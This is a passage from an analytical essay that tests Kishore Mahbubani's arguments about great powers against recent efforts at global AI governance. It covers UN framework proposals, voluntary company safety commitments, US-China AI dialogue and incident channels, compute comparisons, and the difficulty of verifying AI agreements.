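The bloc is fairly harmless so far. Some specialists at the Brookings meeting thought it was mostly for show, with no clear commitments. Xi did promise developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, but this aid has little to do with rules.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) report that George Chen, a consultant who was in Shanghai, described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both, so membership of one does not yet rule out the other.

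### A framework within a year, and the companies

Some of the companies that build the most capable models have made safety promises outside the UN. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks, define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not deploy models that exceeded it. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, a civil-society critique, dismissed these as empty promises and called for a binding global agreement. By Mahbubani's standards, the summit was another ad hoc group, like the G7, and its commitments depend on the companies' goodwill.

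Guterres wants something much broader. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked UN members to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and holding companies to account as governments do in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Singapore's government had appealed at the UN in September for talks on an AI agreement. This is the government's position, not Mahbubani's, but his argument would lead one to expect this kind of step from a small state.

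Any such framework would depend on companies for much of its information. The Brookings specialists complained that outsiders can see little of how leading developers manage risk beyond what those companies publish. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

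Mahbubani has not said how the UN should deal with AI companies, but he has written about the same problem in health. He complained in 2013 that drug companies had too much influence on policy towards the WHO, and that the Gates Foundation could shift other donors' priorities by paying for part of a project. He would presumably distrust an AI agency that relied on grants from the companies it was supposed to oversee. He might also have doubts about the AI for Good Global Commission, launched by a UN agency in July 2026, whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, though its first priority is getting people online.

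His remedy for the IAEA suggests he might instead want a permanent staff of inspectors paid from members' dues. Such a staff would cost more for AI than for nuclear plants, because the best testers could earn far more at the companies they were testing. The inspectors would also need a right of entry. IAEA inspectors have one because governments accepted it by treaty, but no government has accepted anything similar for AI.

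Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) noted, so nearly all of the year he has given governments to negotiate the framework will fall under his successor. Mahbubani has long wanted a strong Secretary-General, chosen on merit. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a candidate.

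## Can the United States and China cooperate on AI while they compete?

Rules for frontier AI will achieve little unless the United States and China accept them. Mahbubani thinks the two countries ought to cooperate, but his account of how great powers behave gives little reason to expect it. In a Bloomberg interview published on 15 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, he said that geopolitics is "a zero-sum game, sadly". He said the leading power always wants to keep its place, and that Washington, though badly divided, is almost unanimous about stopping China. He expected this to continue under any president because it comes from "the logic of geopolitics" and has little to do with personalities.

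He also told Bloomberg that both countries live on a small and fragile planet, and that their common interest in preserving it matters far more than anything either could win through "one-upmanship". He said climate change and "other forces", which he did not name, endanger the planet.

Both claims come from his book *Has China Won?* (2020), which describes the contest as "both inevitable and avoidable", a line quoted in China Books Review's critical review *Not yet, possibly never*. The phrase is contradictory if read literally, but he seems to mean that structural forces make rivalry certain, while shared interests could still keep it from ending in disaster. His main complaint in the book is that the United States began the contest without deciding what it wanted from it. In the South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘wiser’ long-term strategy paves way to No 1 world power* (2024), he said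 the United States could not achieve any of three possible goals: overthrowing the Communist Party, stopping China's growth, or isolating China as Washington once isolated the Soviet Union.

The zero-sum claim can hold at most for the contest for first place, since neither power can win a habitable planet from the other. If it held for all their interests, they would have nothing to cooperate about. A harder problem is that Mahbubani also says common sense "doesn't work" in geopolitics, because the desire to be number one is so deeply ingrained in the human brain. If he is right, governments will ignore his advice. John Mearsheimer, an American scholar whom he has debated, draws a gloomier conclusion from a similar view of great powers. In Asia Society's *Debate*, Mearsheimer argued that China would be "crazy" not to try to dominate Asia, and that the United States would try to prevent it.

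The Cold War suggests that both men are too pessimistic about cooperation between rivals. Werbach points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear war, slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit chemical and biological weapons. They remained rivals, and cooperated only where both could see that they might be ruined.

### Clinton's advice to a leading power

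Mahbubani answers the zero-sum problem mainly by appealing to the leading power's selfishness. In a 2013 essay carried by Outlook India, he quotes Bill Clinton's 2003 speech at Yale. Clinton said that Americans could hold on to power and absolute freedom of movement if they thought these important, or they could try to create "a world with rules and partnerships and habits of behavior" that they would like to live in once they were no longer the superpower. The reasoning is that a country has the most influence over rules while it is on top, and those rules will later bind whoever overtakes it. Mahbubani told the South China Morning Post that supporting multilateralism would be the best way to "constrain, not contain, China".

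Mahbubani has found few American politicians willing to discuss the United States becoming number two. At Davos in 2012 he asked two senators, a congresswoman and a former deputy national security adviser whether Americans were ready for it, and none would acknowledge the possibility in public. Strobe Talbott, who was Clinton's deputy secretary of state, said Clinton largely kept quiet about it while he was president.

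Mahbubani's account of Clinton's argument has changed. In the December 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he has Clinton say that if America is going to be number one forever, it can keep doing what it is doing. That claim isn't in the passage he quoted in 2013, where Clinton presented the choice as one about what Americans believe in. Making the choice depend on whether America expects to stay number one weakens the argument when it is applied to AI, because a government that expects to stay ahead can take it as permission to carry on alone.

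Washington has good reason to expect to stay ahead in computing power. On 6 November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The paper projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia this year, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

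Other evidence makes the American lead look less secure. Horinger's capacity more than quadrupled between March and August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Washington could also choose to narrow its own lead by allowing chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

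The gap between models is also much narrower than the gap in chips. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's AI Index for 2026, puts the best American model 2.7 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese one, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. China may also have a different goal. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. They are developing everything from chips to applications, so a country could lead in computing power but trail in putting AI to use.

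None of this shows that the United States is about to lose first place, and Mahbubani's economic forecasts are a reason for caution. He conceded in 2024 that China's economy had "slipped back" in size at market prices, and said this had produced triumphalism in Washington. If his argument becomes less convincing whenever China's economy has a few bad years, it is a weak basis for rules meant to last decades.

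Competition over AI may even discourage cooperation. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". A president who believes this has a reason to put off rules until America has won.

Clinton gave a better reason for cooperation, which does not depend on American decline. In *Defining the Mission of the 21st Century*, the newspaper version of the Yale speech, Clinton (2003) argued that the United States could win any war alone but "can't build the peace all by ourselves". It could not kill, imprison or occupy all its possible enemies, so it needed more partners. This applies to AI even if American companies stay ahead for good, because their lead will not stop a criminal abroad from using a downloaded model against an American hospital. Mahbubani would do better to quote this part of the speech when he talks to Americans about AI.

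### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have been talking about AI, on and off, since 2024. Two Chinese accounts cover the period up to the spring of 2026: Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The main steps are:

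- **May 2024:** Officials met in Geneva for the first governmental talks on AI, which covered its risks and global governance.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume the official talks, two years after the Geneva meeting.
- **September 2026:** After another summit, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
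- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a commitment would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement. But Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks, and China said only, in its account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

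This is much less than Mahbubani has asked for. He wants Washington and Beijing to pause their contest and deal with global dangers first, but they have kept competing over chips and models. Still, the talks went ahead without a pause, so the rivalry is less of an obstacle to dialogue than his zero-sum claim implies. He points to the similar China policies of Biden and Trump as evidence that the contest does not depend on who is president. Sun notes that both administrations also thought it necessary to keep talking to China about AI.

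The incident channel is probably the most useful of these steps. Xiao Qian, a contributor to the Tsinghua report, warns that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. A channel would let one government tell the other that something was an accident, though the other would still have to believe it.

### Shared danger and trust

Two essays published by Mahbubani's institute, the Asia Research Institute, disagree about whether a common danger is enough to make the United States and China cooperate. Both give only their writers' views, so they are not evidence of what Mahbubani thinks. In one, Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects self-preservation to bring the two countries together and believes a shared perception of threat may be enough. He supports a light "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", under which governments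 would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, what minimum safeguards to require and how to respond together.

Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, is more pessimistic. He describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. He thinks both have already put their own interests ahead of safety.

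Greminger and Capri may each be right about a different danger. Neither government gains if terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, so each has reason to prevent this whatever the other does. But each government wants an AI system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers, whether or not its rival has one. Werbach doubts that either will give up such abilities. Neither could rely on the other's promise to do so without a way to check it, and Sun concedes that verification and a lack of trust are serious obstacles to military agreements.

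Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images. It concluded that one building was operating partly because there were cars parked in front and signs that its cooling fans were turning. The two governments could probably monitor a limit on the size of data centres in much the same way. But satellite images cannot show what a model inside the building can do, or whether anyone tested it.

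Mahbubani does not propose a way to verify AI agreements, but he thinks trust grows when leaders meet. In the December 2025 podcast interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he told the host, Max Chernov, that people invented diplomacy for talking to enemies. He gave the example of Singapore and Indonesia, which quarreled after Singapore hanged two Indonesian marines and Indonesians burned its embassy in response. Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew later went to Indonesia and laid flowers on the marines' graves, and he and President Suharto became close. The story shows that a personal gesture can settle a quarrel about the past. An AI agreement is harder because it concerns what each side might secretly do next, and two presidents on good terms still could not be sure what each other's laboratories were building.

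### Does he excuse China?

Mahbubani's critics say he asks hard questions only of Washington. China Books Review called *Has China Won?* "a stream of provocations aimed almost exclusively at the United States". Its reviewer noted that the worst strategic mistake Mahbubani finds in China's conduct is alienating American business. The Irish Times review found the book "jarringly dispassionate" about China. Dembowski, in *Kishore Mahbubani asks*, wrote that Mahbubani offers no serious evidence that Xi feels accountable to his people. A more sympathetic reviewer for the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank, rejected the charge that Mahbubani is anti-American and agreed with him about many of America's strategic mistakes since the Cold War.

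Orville Schell, an American scholar of China, pressed Mahbubani on this in the March 2024 debate, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The United States, China, and the Future of the Global Order* (2024). Schell called the relationship "a dance between two partners" and asked why China had antagonized Canada, Sweden, Norway, Australia and India. He said nine American administrations had supported engagement with China and that Xi had ended it.

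Mahbubani replied that China is imperfect and that most countries have disputes with somebody. He said that China had been "far too assertive" in the South China Sea, and that the "nine-dash line" marking its claims there was a huge mistake with no basis in international law. On China's political system, he said that most governments deal with whoever is in power, as the UN Charter's rule against interference requires. He added that the United States had courted China in 1971, when Mao Zedong was its leader.

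These are reasonable answers about whether to deal with China, but they leave open whether China will keep its side of a bargain. Schell made that point near the end of the debate. He agreed that the two countries must learn to cooperate, but said that problems such as climate change and pandemics require reciprocity, which was "exactly what's missing". He noted that John Kerry had worked on climate for decades without getting very far. Mahbubani used his last turn to repeat the boat analogy and his call for a pause, but did not address reciprocity.

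He avoided a similar question in May 2026, when Bloomberg's interviewer asked about China's detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. He answered that the West uses the issue as a political tool and has lost its credibility over Gaza. That may explain why many governments ignore Western criticism, but he did not address what China did to the detainees.

For AI, the objection about reciprocity is the more serious one. An incident channel requires a change of attitude in Washington, but it also depends on Beijing reporting its own failures. China withheld early patient data from the WHO during the pandemic. American companies and agencies would have to be just as candid, and they too have secrets to protect. Mahbubani's rule that a "benevolent great power" is an oxymoron gives no reason to trust either government without checks.

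### Would a G2 be an improvement?

The day before the Bloomberg interview appeared, Mahbubani was more hopeful about what one president could do. In *What will be the main long-term impact of the Trump-Xi summit?*, Mahbubani (2026) wrote that Trump might be remembered for creating a "G2 world", as Nixon is remembered for going to China. He meant a world in which the United States accepts China as a peer. He argued that the real fight over China policy would be between Trump and the Washington establishment rather than between Trump and Xi. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Bloomberg that personalities do not matter.

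A G2 is also hard to reconcile with his case for giving everyone a voice. In December 2025 he had said that the coming world would be "multi-civilizational", multipolar and multilateral. Rule by two powers might be multi-civilizational, but it would not be multipolar or multilateral. It would exclude more than three quarters of the world's people, and Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia would have no more say than they had under Western dominance.

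The two ideas are compatible if a G2 means only that Washington stops trying to hold China down. Mahbubani also told Chernov that without fair multilateral rules the world might split between the United States and China, leaving other countries with a very difficult choice. Accepting China as an equal would make such a split less likely. But it would not by itself give other countries a part in making the rules, and he did not explain in the article how a G2 would bring them in.

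Capri instead wants "middle powers" to build new safety institutions, with the large European economies at the centre and Australia, Canada and Japan in important roles. That would spread power more widely than a G2, but most of those countries are Western, so it would not address Mahbubani's complaint either. Mahbubani puts more faith in groups such as ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose members he says have more room to manoeuvre when they act together.

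Sun denies that US-Chinese cooperation on AI would amount to a G2, and suggests a way to widen it. The two countries could first persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. This is quicker than starting with 193 governments, and few governments would object to the result on nuclear weapons. But on a question such as who may publish a powerful model's weights, countries like Kenya or Singapore would want to be involved before Washington and Beijing settled the terms.
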